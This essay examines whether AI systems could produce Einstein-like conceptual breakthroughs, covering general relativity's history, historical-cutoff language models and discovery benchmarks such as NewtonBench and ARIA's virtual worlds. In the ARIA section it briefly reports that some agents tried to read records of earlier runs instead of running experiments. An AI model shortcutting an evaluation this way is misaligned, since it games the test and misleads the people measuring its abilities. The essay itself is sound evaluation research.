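Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity covered observers who move at constant velocity. In 1907, while writing a review of the theory, he realized that a man falling from a roof does not feel gravity, and that if the man lets go of an apple, it floats beside him. Einstein later called this the happiest thought of his life. Someone in a sealed box that accelerates through empty space feels the floor push up, and everything they drop reaches the floor as it would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region, which is known as the equivalence principle.

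By 1912 Einstein had worked out that gravity should bend light and slow clocks, and realised that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, helped him with it. They wanted an equation with the curvature of space-time on one side and matter and energy on the other. Grossmann identified the right starting point, the Riemann tensor, an array of quantities that describes how a space curves at each point. He then derived a simpler tensor from it that was nearly the one in the final theory.

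The equation also had to give Newton's law wherever gravity is weak and unchanging. Grossmann concluded that it did not, so he and Einstein abandoned the tensor. Their mistake was in their assumptions about weak fields, not in the geometry. In 1913 they published a different theory, whose ten complicated equations had no clear geometric meaning. Einstein spent two years defending it.

By the summer of 1915 he knew that the theory got Mercury's orbit wrong and could not handle rotation. He went back to the idea that the equations should hold in every coordinate system, and in November he sent the Prussian Academy a new paper every week for four weeks. The paper of 18 November explained Mercury's orbit. The paper of 25 November contained the final equations:

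Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ

Here gᵢₖ determines distances and times, Rᵢₖ and R describe curvature, Tᵢₖ describes matter and energy, and κ is a constant that depends on the strength of gravity.

Zahavy regards the work of 1913 to 1915 as mostly a search for equations that satisfy fixed requirements. He thinks a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and perhaps also find the mistake about weak fields. The long proofs and calculations of late 2026 make this easy to believe. But he thinks no such model could have come up with the equivalence principle, because the data contained no error for a machine to reduce and because Einstein relied on physical experience that a language model does not have.

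### The 43 arcseconds

Zahavy argues that a program that learns by reducing its errors would have made no progress in 1907, because Newton's theory was almost perfectly accurate and astronomers attributed its one known failure, Mercury's orbit, to a hypothetical planet, Vulcan.

Whether Mercury's failure was negligible depends on how one scores it. Mercury circles the sun about 415 times in a century, and each circuit is 1,296,000 arcseconds, so it travels about 538 million arcseconds. The unexplained advance of its orbit was 43 arcseconds, and

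43 / 538,000,000 ≈ 0.00000008

or 8 parts in 100 million. Many programs train on the square of the error, which here is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. A program that scored Newton's theory this way would have no reason to change it.

Astronomers judge the gap between a theory's prediction and a measurement by comparing it with the measurement's uncertainty. Einstein's paper of 18 November 1915 gave the unexplained advance of Mercury's perihelion as 45 arcseconds per century, plus or minus 5, which is nine times the uncertainty. If the 5 is a standard error, chance would produce such a discrepancy less than once in a billion billion tries, and the square of the ratio is 81, when it should average about 1 for a correct theory. Astronomers could be this sure of so small an effect because the advance builds up from one orbit to the next, while the errors of separate observations do not.

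So there was a strong error signal in 1907, and any program that took the measurement uncertainties into account would have found it. Einstein knew about it, since he wrote to a friend in December 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's motion with a new theory of gravity. By Zahavy's own account, Mercury's motion later counted against the 1913 theory.

Zahavy's argument survives in a weaker form, because astronomers could tell from the signal that something was wrong, but not what. Nobody knew Vulcan's mass or distance from the sun, so astronomers could choose values that produced the advance exactly. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing Newton's law instead. If gravity weakens with distance as 1/r²⁺ᵟ instead of 1/r², a nearly circular orbit turns by about δ/2 of a revolution per orbit. Setting δ/2 to 8 parts in 100 million gives an exponent of 2.00000016, the value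 Hall proposed. A symbolic regression program that could adjust the exponent might well have returned the same formula.

Adding the planet Vulcan or adopting Hall's exponent would make Newton's theory fit Mercury's orbit perfectly, even on the astronomers' stricter scoring. Evidence from outside Mercury's orbit counted against both. Nobody could find Vulcan, and in 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the moon's orbit ruled out Hall's exponent.

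General relativity has no number to adjust. It says that in each orbit the ellipse turns by

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

radians, where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, c the speed of light, a Mercury's average distance from the sun and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. Astronomers knew all five, and the formula gives 43 arcseconds a century. A program that penalised adjustable numbers would therefore prefer Einstein's theory to Vulcan if both were on its list. Zahavy's reply is that it might never get there, since curved space-time makes a theory more complicated before it makes it simpler. That is a fair objection to programs that demand an improvement at every step, but not to programs that develop several unfinished theories side by side.

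Einstein's most important clue was the equality of gravitational and inertial mass, which Newton confirmed to about one part in a thousand and Loránd Eötvös later confirmed to one part in a billion. Newton's theory fits this equality perfectly but doesn't explain it. Each better measurement left less error for a program to reduce, yet made the coincidence harder to dismiss. A program that only reduced errors would miss such clues, as AI-Newton did when it simply merged the two masses.

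### Contradictions between accepted theories

A machine could also look for conflicts between theories, which requires no new data. In Newton's theory, if the sun moved, its pull on the earth would change at once, but under special relativity no influence travels faster than light. Zahavy concedes that an AI might notice such a conflict, much as software finds a bug in code. Shalyt and colleagues want to build a system that would propose temporary axioms, use algebra software to deduce their consequences, and treat any contradiction as the error to reduce.

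Zahavy answers that finding a bug is different from fixing it, and the history of theories of gravity supports him. Between 1912 and 1913, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström removed the conflict between Newtonian gravity and special relativity with a theory much simpler than Einstein's. In its final version, all bodies still fall at the same rate. But the theory predicts that light does not bend and that Mercury's orbit turns backwards by about 7 arcseconds a century.

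A search for consistent theories could therefore have produced Nordström's as well as Einstein's, and an anomaly known since 1859 would have been enough to choose between them. This is close to the mechanism that the sceptics say they cannot see, in which contradictions prompt the search and old, unexplained measurements are used to test the resulting theories. Nobody has yet shown a machine doing this with a theory that people did not already know.

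Einstein's equations can also be reached without starting from the equivalence principle or imagining a falling man. The AI researcher Zheng-Xin Yong pointed this out in a reply to Zahavy, which *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises. Richard Feynman started from special relativity and quantum theory and assumed that a massless particle with spin 2 carries gravity (the particle of light has spin 1). Requiring the theory to be consistent then leads largely by deduction to general relativity. But Feynman used physics from decades after 1915, and he knew which equations he should end up with.

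### How new was the equivalence principle?

The equivalence principle itself looks less mysterious in separate steps. In Newton's physics a dropped apple accelerates at

a = (m_g/m_i)g

where m_g is the mass that gravity pulls on, m_i is the mass that resists acceleration, and g is the strength of gravity. The two masses are equal, so a = g for the apple and for the falling man. Relative to him, the apple's acceleration is g − g = 0, so it floats. A physics student could work this out from Newton's laws.

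Einstein added the claim that no experiment, including experiments with light, could distinguish gravity from acceleration. He had done something similar in 1905, when he extended an argument of Galileo's to electricity and light. Galileo had argued that people in a closed cabin cannot tell from falling or thrown objects whether their ship is at rest or sailing steadily. The other ideas Einstein used were also old. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and Maxwell's electromagnetism provided an example of a field theory.

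A language model could easily propose that a principle known to hold in mechanics holds in all of physics. It could propose the same for a thousand other principles, but most of the results would be worthless. Shalyt and colleagues say that "novelty is cheap" when the space of ideas is large, and that the hard part is estimating which idea will be worth pursuing. Einstein made such a proposal about mechanics and worked on it for eight years before it explained anything that astronomers had measured.

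The journalist Ian Leslie (2026), in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, thinks that great scientists are guided by conviction. Einstein was sure that nature is a unified whole, and Michael Faraday expected the forces of nature to be connected because he believed God had created them. Zahavy also suggests that inventive machines may need strong beliefs about how the world should be. Leslie thinks that only humans think this way for now, but programmers can write a preference for unified theories into a program's score, as the makers of AI Feynman did with symmetry. Knowing how far to trust that preference is harder, since the same conviction led Einstein to spend his last thirty years on a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism that he never found.

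### Does the jump need a body?

Zahavy's other reason is that Einstein imagined what falling feels like, whereas a language model processes words about falling without any experience of it. He proposes a world model, a network that simulates an environment. He thinks a video generator such as Google's Veo is not enough, since it shows an apple falling only because that is what usually comes next in its training data. An interactive model such as Genie lets a user act and see the consequences. A future version might let an AI cut the elevator's cable and watch what happens inside.

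Such a simulation could show the apple floating, but probably not the part of the principle that went beyond Newton. Light crosses an elevator three metres wide in ten billionths of a second. In that time gravity bends it down by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton. A world model could not learn from video that light bends, and no one has ever felt it happen. Einstein inferred the bending from the principle. World models might still be good places to try out ideas, but the orbit-predicting networks of Vafa and colleagues, which Zahavy himself cites, show that accurate prediction does not guarantee a correct law.

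Balani and Panda offer Max Planck as a counterexample. In December 1900 he introduced his portions of energy using Ludwig Boltzmann's counting method, which he had long distrusted. He later called the step "an act of desperation". It involved no imagined sensation, so at least one famous scientific leap did not depend on having a body.

Their own explanation is less convincing. They think that Planck gave up classical physics because it predicted an infinite amount of radiation, and that a machine will give up a rule only if it suffers some physical penalty that grows with its errors. But Planck was responding in 1900 to new measurements that disagreed with Wien's formula, and the prediction of infinite radiation became a well-known problem only later. Their proposal would also have failed for Mercury's orbit, where the decisive error was tiny. They have not tested whether such a machine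 would form better hypotheses.

*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) defends the narrower view that some abductions need no body. Farmer's example is the discovery that two structures from different fields are the same. Einstein's identification of gravity with acceleration was arguably such a discovery. Farmer reports that a model looked at a diagram from a theory of gravitational waves, suggested that its central mathematics matched a method astronomers use to map matter from slight distortions in images of galaxies, and then verified the match. He presents this as a single counterexample to the claim that models can never perform abduction, not as evidence of what they can generally do.

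A larger test covers one part of the jump, giving up an obvious answer. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) gave 14 language models small mathematical structures with a missing piece. In the simplest problem, the natural choice for the piece is a set with one element. An added condition requires an operation on the set that changes something, leaves one element in place, and changes nothing when done twice. The set may have at most three elements, so the correct answer has exactly three, one that stays and two that swap places.

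Three of the models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the added condition, and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with it. So these models can abandon a default, but Shi and colleagues gave them both the condition that ruled it out and the form of the answer. In 1907 Einstein had to work out for himself that a theory of gravity must treat falling and floating alike.

### New constructions in mathematics

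Mathematics gives better evidence that machines can invent. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs among its 100 points. Erdős knew of grids that do slightly better as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, in the sense that for every ε > 0 the number of pairs eventually stays below n¹⁺ᵋ. The disproof means that for some fixed ε, arbitrarily large arrangements beat this limit. According to Shalyt and colleagues, the model combined techniques from two fields of mathematics.

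In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles on networks. Each point in the network gets one of k colors, and each link has a rule by which the color at one end fixes the color at the other. If some coloring satisfies every link, it is easy to find by guessing the color of one point, following the links, and trying another color if that fails. The conjecture is that the puzzle becomes extremely hard when nearly all, but not all, of the links can be satisfied. With enough colors, even telling a network where 99 percent of the links can be satisfied from one where at most 1 percent can is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains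 a completely new construction.

These results show that language models can do more than restate their training text. Experts had tried to solve both problems for years, and the training text contained no solutions to copy. The results also weaken the objection that models merely recombine existing ideas, because combining two fields in a new way was enough to overturn a belief that many mathematicians held.

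However, people had already stated both conjectures and defined every term in them. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, separates finding an object of a known kind from inventing a new kind of object. By 1824 Niels Abel had shown that no general formula of the usual type solves equations of the fifth degree. Some of these equations do have such solutions, but no list of examples could explain which ones. Évariste Galois explained it by attaching to each equation a group, a set of ways to rearrange its solutions, though nobody had asked him for such an object. Gangloff thinks that current systems cannot make this kind of invention, but he acknowledges that he is inferring this from what they have produced so far. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came two months after he wrote.

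A physical premise must also make a claim about nature that could be false. A mathematician who invents a curved geometry has succeeded if it is consistent. Riemann's geometry had existed for sixty years before Einstein claimed that the space around the sun is curved. Machines that invent mathematics could supply physicists with more such geometries, but choosing one and asserting that nature follows it is a separate step.

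### Obedient students

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, attributes the problem to how models are trained. "We're currently building very obedient students, not revolutionaries," he wrote. He had been an excellent student and then, by his own account, a mediocre researcher, because he found it hard to question what he had learned. Developers test models on difficult questions with known answers, the kind of exam he used to do well in. Copernicus, by contrast, had to contradict nearly everything that a model trained in his day would have learned from.

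Before the mathematical results, Wolf predicted that AI would produce a proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, and said that this would not count as a paradigm shift. He said the same of move 37, the surprising move that helped DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016, because it was still a good answer to a question set by the rules. He thought the equivalent of Einstein's work would be to invent the game. For mathematics, he suggested connecting unrelated fields in a way that opens a new area of research. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture made a connection, but whether it opens a new area depends on what mathematicians do next.

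His complaint is about how companies train their models, so it does not show that no machine could be revolutionary. Shalyt and colleagues similarly argue that training rewards answers that look sensible to most experts, while a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts until it is accepted. They want systems that can keep pursuing an unpopular idea for a long time while collecting evidence for and against it. GPT-6 Astra has already contradicted experts by marking several physicists' official solutions as wrong, but it was correcting calculations by standards that the physicists shared. A model trained to doubt everything would be no better than an obedient one unless it could also identify which doubts to pursue.

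### The empty category

Shalyt and colleagues' third category, new mathematical frameworks, includes calculus and general relativity but nothing by an AI. OpenAI's later Yang–Mills proof would not change that, because it gave an existing framework a firmer basis.

This gap is weaker evidence about the 2009 letter's objection than it may seem. Shalyt and colleagues place the Standard Model of particle physics in their second category, new equations and laws. Their first category, new solutions, includes Robert Laughlin's theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect, which describes electrons in a thin layer under a strong magnetic field. Laughlin shared a Nobel Prize for this theory. Anderson would surely have called both achievements new physics, yet a machine could match either one and leave the third category empty.

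The third category also includes work from a field that Anderson helped to start in the 1970s, the study of spin glasses, which are materials whose atomic magnets point in disordered directions. Giorgio Parisi's theory of these materials replaced the single number that physicists had used to describe order with a hierarchy of numbers. Parisi did not have to change the fundamental laws or wait for a larger particle collider, so if a machine proposed a framework of this kind, physicists could test its predictions in ordinary laboratories.

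## Tests that withhold the known theory

A language model of 2026 can explain general relativity and derive its equations, but its training text contains thousands of accounts of both, so its answers are no evidence that it could have discovered the theory. Telling it to ignore those accounts doesn't help, because nobody can check whether it does. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms. A model trained on accounts of a discovery may still recognise it, as it may recognise Newton's law in the reworded problems of LLM-SRBench.

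Researchers have tried to keep the answer out of a model's training data more thoroughly, either by using only text from before the discovery or by inventing a world with laws that nobody has written about.

### The Einstein test

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This account comes from *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report by Philip Ball in *Nature*.

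The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds, because Einstein had already published the equivalence principle in 1907. In 1911 he used it to calculate that light passing the sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the value in his final theory. Training data running to the end of 1911 would include both papers. The model would still have to find the curved geometry and the field equations, but Zahavy already thinks a language model could plausibly do that. To test whether a model could make Einstein's jump to the equivalence principle, the training data would have to stop in 1906.

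Five researchers published a fuller protocol in May 2026, which they call the Einstein Test:

1. The developers submit the design of their system and its training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and collects what people knew before it. The system has access to this material and no other outside knowledge.
3. The team describes the unsolved problems of the time, without drawing attention to clues that only hindsight makes important.
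4. The system can ask for experiments. The team supplies the results if scientists of the period had them or could have obtained them.
5. The run ends when the system says it has succeeded, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. It passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The fourth step is a real improvement on a model that only reads, since Coulomb needed his own apparatus to find his law.

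The fifth step is harsher than history was, because Einstein would have failed it with his theory of 1913.

Formal equivalence can also be too lenient. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for differences in the speed of light caused by the earth's motion through the ether. Their instrument stood on a stone slab floating in mercury, and it found no difference of the expected size. As Djajadikerta recounts, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it become shorter in the direction of travel. An object of length L₀ moving at speed v would have the length

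L = L₀√(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At the earth's orbital speed of 30 km per second, this shortens the whole planet by about 6 cm. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 contains the same formula, but it follows there from a new understanding of space and time, with no need for an ether. By then Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had equations for light and electricity that gave the same predictions as Einstein's. A committee that compared only the mathematics would have to pass a system that reproduced their work and kept the ether. The judges would need to ask what the symbols mean, as Kuhn did with Ohm's law.

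The test also depends on developers not knowing which theory it withholds, and there are few breakthroughs of this size to choose from. Developers could guess that relativity, quantum mechanics or evolution will come up and design their systems accordingly. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a benchmark drawn from texts of 1831 to 1930, and states that "it is now too late to create a genuinely sequestered test set."

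### A model that stops at 1900

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, has tried a simpler test. He trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis, which has 3.3 billion adjustable numbers, on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. He hoped the model would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. His prompts described phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and included Einstein's thought experiment about an elevator.

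One of the model's answers about the photoelectric effect described light as breaking up into a large number of independent pulses. Zhang considers this close to the idea of light quanta, the packets of energy that Einstein proposed in 1905. But the model did not develop the idea, and most of its attempts failed. It produced plausible physical language, mostly by imitating old texts, without working out how the phenomena were related.

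Even the remark about pulses may have come from those texts. In the 1890s George Stokes and others explained X-rays as a rapid succession of independent pulses in the ether. A model trained on accounts of this theory could have applied the description to ordinary light.

Einstein's argument in 1905 went much further. If n particles move independently in a box of volume V₀, the chance of finding them all in a part of it with volume V is

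(V/V₀)ⁿ

Using Wien's formula for radiation, Einstein calculated the corresponding chance for light of frequency ν and total energy E. In modern notation, it is

(V/V₀)^(E/hν)

The light therefore behaves like E/hν independent particles, each with energy hν. If one particle gives all its energy to an electron that needs energy W to escape from the metal, the electron leaves with at most hν − W. Brighter light should free more electrons without making them faster, and light of too low a frequency should free none. None of these predictions follow from the model's remark about pulses, which contains nothing about frequency.

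Einstein's argument from volumes uses Wien's formula, published in 1896, and statistical reasoning that is older still, so the cut-off was not the obstacle here. A model with a 1900 cut-off would have to be told about Philipp Lenard's 1902 finding that brighter light does not produce faster electrons, but Einstein's argument does not need it.

The elevator prompt contains the idea that Zahavy thinks no language model could have had, so a sensible answer about gravity and acceleration would show only that the model could develop that idea. The Einstein Test's third step is meant to exclude this "guiding hand". Excluding it completely is hard, because even a list of unsolved problems would help the system decide where to look. In 1907 nobody had given Einstein the equality of gravitational and inertial mass as a problem to solve.

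### How later facts slip in

A historical model's success would be weak evidence if its training text contained the answer. The best-documented leaks are in Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They used a program to find and remove documents with phrases from later periods. Yet an earlier, smaller version could state that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The full version can give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

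Later facts get into collections of old documents because some libraries record the wrong dates and because modern editors add introductions and footnotes. The newest text-recognition software makes fewer mistakes on scanned pages than older programs, but it sometimes inserts modern facts that are not on the page.

Researchers can look for leaks by measuring how improbable a description of an event is under a language model. The model assigns a probability p to each piece of text, given what came before. Adding up −log₂ p over the description and dividing by its length in bytes (roughly, its number of characters) gives the surprise in bits per byte. A 100-byte description that scores 1.2 has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ under the model. The absolute number means little, but it should rise for events after the cut-off.

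Levine and colleagues tried this on nearly 5,000 events from *The New York Times*. Talkie's measured surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test several historical models, including their own TypewriterLM, with a 1913 cut-off. Measured surprise rose after the historical models' cut-offs but stayed fairly level across the whole period for the modern Llama 3.1. Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about the events, counting a correct answer as knowledge if the event came before the cut-off and as a leak if it came after.

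These tests can show that most later knowledge is missing, but that is not enough for an Einstein test. One footnote about relativity in a reprinted Victorian textbook would hardly change an average over thousands of events, but it might reveal the answer. The testing team would need to search specifically for later physics, including early hints in unfamiliar wording.

Leaks can also happen after the main training, when developers teach the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had one modern model grade Talkie's answers and another hold practice conversations with it. After this training, the smaller version wrote in lists, like a modern web page. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting a training answer only if its words, apart from common ones such as "the" and "this", came from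 a particular passage written before 1913. This should keep modern terms such as "photon" out of the answers, although a modern model helped write some of the questions.

### Why failure proves little

Hla's model was too weak for its failure to say much about machines in general. Luo and colleagues compared historical models on multiple-choice questions from school science tests. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25 percent:

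| Model | Text up to | Adjustable numbers | Easier questions | Harder questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hla's model | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of these questions require knowledge that nobody had in 1900. Levine and colleagues compared Talkie with an otherwise identical model trained on the modern web, and found that removing the anachronistic questions from their own tests roughly halved the gap between the two. But a model that does no better than guessing on the harder school questions was unlikely to discover quantum mechanics.

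The main shortage is text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as many as Hla had. Much of the old text is also full of scanning errors. In one experiment by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on the raw output of conventional scanning software learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

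Talkie and TypewriterLM were trained mostly or entirely on English text, but Boltzmann, Wien, Planck and Einstein published mainly in German. Royal Society papers make up only 0.13 percent of TypewriterLM's text, though its books also include science. A physicist who had read only English books would also have struggled to make Einstein's discoveries.

An Einstein test requires a model to write its own answer, which historical models have particular trouble doing. Underwood and colleagues found that these models did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to authentic answers from the period, but that commercial models were better at writing answers.

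Some evidence suggests that historical models can go beyond what they have read. Levine and colleagues gave a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, to models trained on text from before 1931 and asked them to write new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, Talkie, one of these models, wrote the function that decodes it. The solution differed from the example by one character, a minus sign in place of a plus. All the correct programs were about this simple, but the models' success rate rose slowly with their size.

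Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Models like that were far from doing research in theoretical physics. Unless developers find ways for models to learn much more from each page, there may never be enough old text to train one as capable as GPT-6 Astra for a fair Einstein test.

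Wolf suggested in 2025 getting around this by testing a modern model on a discovery made after its training ended. The model could then be as large as its developers liked. But it is hard to find a recent discovery that is comparable to special relativity and that scientists had not already hinted at in print.

If a historical model passed without leaks or leading prompts, it would be the most direct answer yet to Anderson and Abrahams, because a machine would have produced the ideas that started a revolution. But its examiners would still have chosen the problem and known from history which answer was later accepted, advantages that a machine in Einstein's position in 1907 would not have.

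### Altered laws in NewtonBench

Invented worlds avoid the shortage of old text, so the largest modern models can take part. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, started with laws from twelve areas of physics, including Newton's law of gravity, Hooke's law for springs and Snell's law for light. They changed the formulas by swapping operations or altering exponents. In one of these worlds, for example, gravity might follow

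F = Cm₁m₂/r³

instead of having r² at the bottom. They also changed the units of the constant C so that both sides of the equation still matched. An easy law has one or two changes, a medium law has one or two more, and a hard law one or two more again.

The agent has to choose its own experiments, whereas LLM-SRBench supplies a finished table of data. In the simplest setting, the agent picks two masses and a distance and receives the force. In the harder settings, the law is part of a larger system, such as one body orbiting another. The agent observes the motion and has to work out the force from it, using other equations that the test supplies. Each of the 108 altered laws appears in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks.

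An answer counts as correct if it has the right mathematical form, whatever the values of its constants. GPT-5, the best model in the study, had these success rates:

| Setting | Easy laws | Medium laws | Hard laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law on its own | 90.3% | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| Simple system | 92.4% | 81.9% | 64.6% |
| Complex system | 72.9% | 63.2% | 40.3% |

It averaged 75.9 percent, while GPT-4.1, released a few months earlier, averaged 5.8 percent. Both models are from 2025, so the models of late 2026 may perform differently. The results show that a language model can find a law it could not have memorised. However, small random errors in the measurements greatly reduced the success rates, and real measurements always have errors.

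Letting the models write and run programs raised GPT-4.1's average to 18.9 percent but slightly lowered that of o4-mini, a stronger model, from 47.8 to 45.1 percent. Zheng and colleagues found that the stronger models tended to stop exploring too early, using the programs to improve a formula that already fitted fairly well instead of looking for a different one. Astronomers did something similar when they kept adjusting Vulcan's mass and orbit.

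*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines why agents fail, using the unsuccessful runs of a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On NewtonBench, the most common error was making claims that the agent's own data did not support. In about a quarter of the failures, the agent recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. Kuhn thought scientists are often right to do this because a theory with a long record of success deserves some patience, but an agent's first guess about an unfamiliar world has no such record.

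To remedy this, they made the agent keep a written tree of its hypotheses. After each experiment, it checks every hypothesis against all the data and marks each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. This improved accuracy on NewtonBench by up to 19.9 percent relative to the best alternative method. The agent's tendency to keep a belief therefore seems to come at least partly from how people organise its work, which they can change without building a new model.

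### ARIA's five worlds

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that NewtonBench gives the agent the quantities that matter. Mass, distance and force keep their usual meanings, and only the formula is new. Kuhn's example of Ohm's law suggests that finding the formula is normal science.

ARIA, a British agency that funds research, gave its agent less guidance. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, one each for physics, chemistry, genetics, ecology and cause and effect. Each world has about five rules that differ from those on Earth, and three to six instruments for acting on the world or measuring it. ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they do not end up in the training text of future models.

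The agent, Albert, divides the work among several copies of a language model. The first explores the world. Then the second proposes hypotheses and experiments, the third chooses which to pursue, and the fourth carries out the experiment. These three repeat their steps until the third decides they have found all the rules or 24 hours have passed. A fifth copy summarises the records when they grow too long.

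Albert found all five chemistry rules with GPT-5.5 and two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in physics, genetics or ecology, and there were some rules in those fields that no model found. Scores rose considerably in the six months before June 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

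The scoring is generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. If a model has an even chance of finding each of five rules, independently of the others, it finds 2.5 in an average run, but the best of three runs averages about 3.4. Wrong rules don't lower the score, so a model could also gain by submitting a long list of guesses, even if most were false and the list explained little.

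Contamination occurred even in these tests, though no book contained the answers. In early runs, some agents found records of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing the experiments. ARIA then isolated the runs from one another. The agency also worries that when language models help design such worlds, the rules may be easy for language models to guess.

### When nobody says what to measure

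A test could come closer to measuring concept formation by making the agent work out what matters. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticises earlier tests for doing little to examine the conceptual part of discovery. Its agents place particles in simulated worlds with unusual forces, watch them move, and must submit a law and an explanation in words. Part of the score depends on how well the law predicts the paths of new particles.

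Another test, *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), uses simulated rooms containing balls. The first room has ordinary physics, fixed colors and a gray tile that does nothing. Fourteen others each change one physical law. An agent exploring freely cannot assume that properties physicists usually ignore, such as color, are irrelevant. Discovering that color matters would be more like Snow's work on cholera than Koch's, because anyone can see color. To require a discovery like Koch's, the designers would have to hide a cause that none of the agent's instruments measures directly.

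The orbit-predicting networks showed that correct prediction is a poor measure of success in such a test. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT, who worked on those networks, thinks tests should also consider how simple a theory is and how much it explains. These standards would at least distinguish a law from a long list of exceptions.

Some tests have no known answer to withhold. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) includes 118 problems from current research in six fields, with about eight million data points. The task is to find formulas that predict new observations better than published formulas do, while satisfying known scientific constraints. Such a formula would be a candidate for a real law, unlike one found in an invented world. Models sometimes succeed, but not reliably, and they often fail to choose the best formula they have found.

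Invented worlds have a different weakness as tests of whether machine learning can produce scientific revolutions. The designer writes the true laws in advance, usually in terms that physicists already understand, and an agent that knows its world is artificial has little reason to trust ordinary physics. It can easily drop Newton's law, whereas a physicist in 1907 had to weigh the small error in Mercury's orbit against two centuries of successful predictions.

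Designers could recreate that situation by giving an agent a theory that explains nearly all of its observations but leaves a small discrepancy. In some worlds the cause would be an unseen planet, as with Neptune, and in others a fault in the law, as with Mercury. Running many such worlds would show whether an agent could tell the two cases apart. The history of astronomy has too few examples to show this.

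## What would count as evidence of a machine-driven paradigm change

A test in an invented world has an answer key. A real paradigm change has none, so anyone who claims that a machine has caused one should say in advance what evidence would count. Five criteria seem necessary:

1. The proposal changes concepts or standards, not only a formula.
2. It predicts something that nobody has yet observed, and later observations confirm it.
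3. The machine, not the people using it, supplied the decisive step.
4. The answer was not in the machine's training data, prompts or design.
5. A scientific community reorganises its work around the proposal.

If a paradigm change did not require new concepts or standards, every equation that fits its data well would count as a revolution, including Coulomb's law. Kuhn's example of Ohm's law suggests checking whether accepting the proposal forces anyone to change what a symbol means.

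Evidence of a paradigm change should include a new prediction because people can adjust a theory to fit results they already have, as astronomers did with Vulcan. Kaiser and colleagues use the term "ontological extrapolation" for successfully predicting something that nobody can measure yet. Copernicus's theory implied that Venus should have phases like the moon's, and astronomers saw them some 60 years after his death. Physicists waited about 25 years to detect the neutrino and about 50 to detect the Higgs boson. But a confirmed prediction is not enough by itself. The discovery of Neptune strengthened Newton's theory instead of replacing it, and the Titius–Bode formula passed two tests before it failed.

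It matters whether a person or the machine took the decisive step. Galileo needed a telescope to see the phases of Venus, but nobody credits the telescope with the new astronomy. It also matters whether the machine could have copied the answer, which is why the Einstein Test excludes later texts. A system that passed that test would show that a machine can produce revolutionary ideas, but it would not cause a revolution, because physicists have already reorganised their work around relativity.

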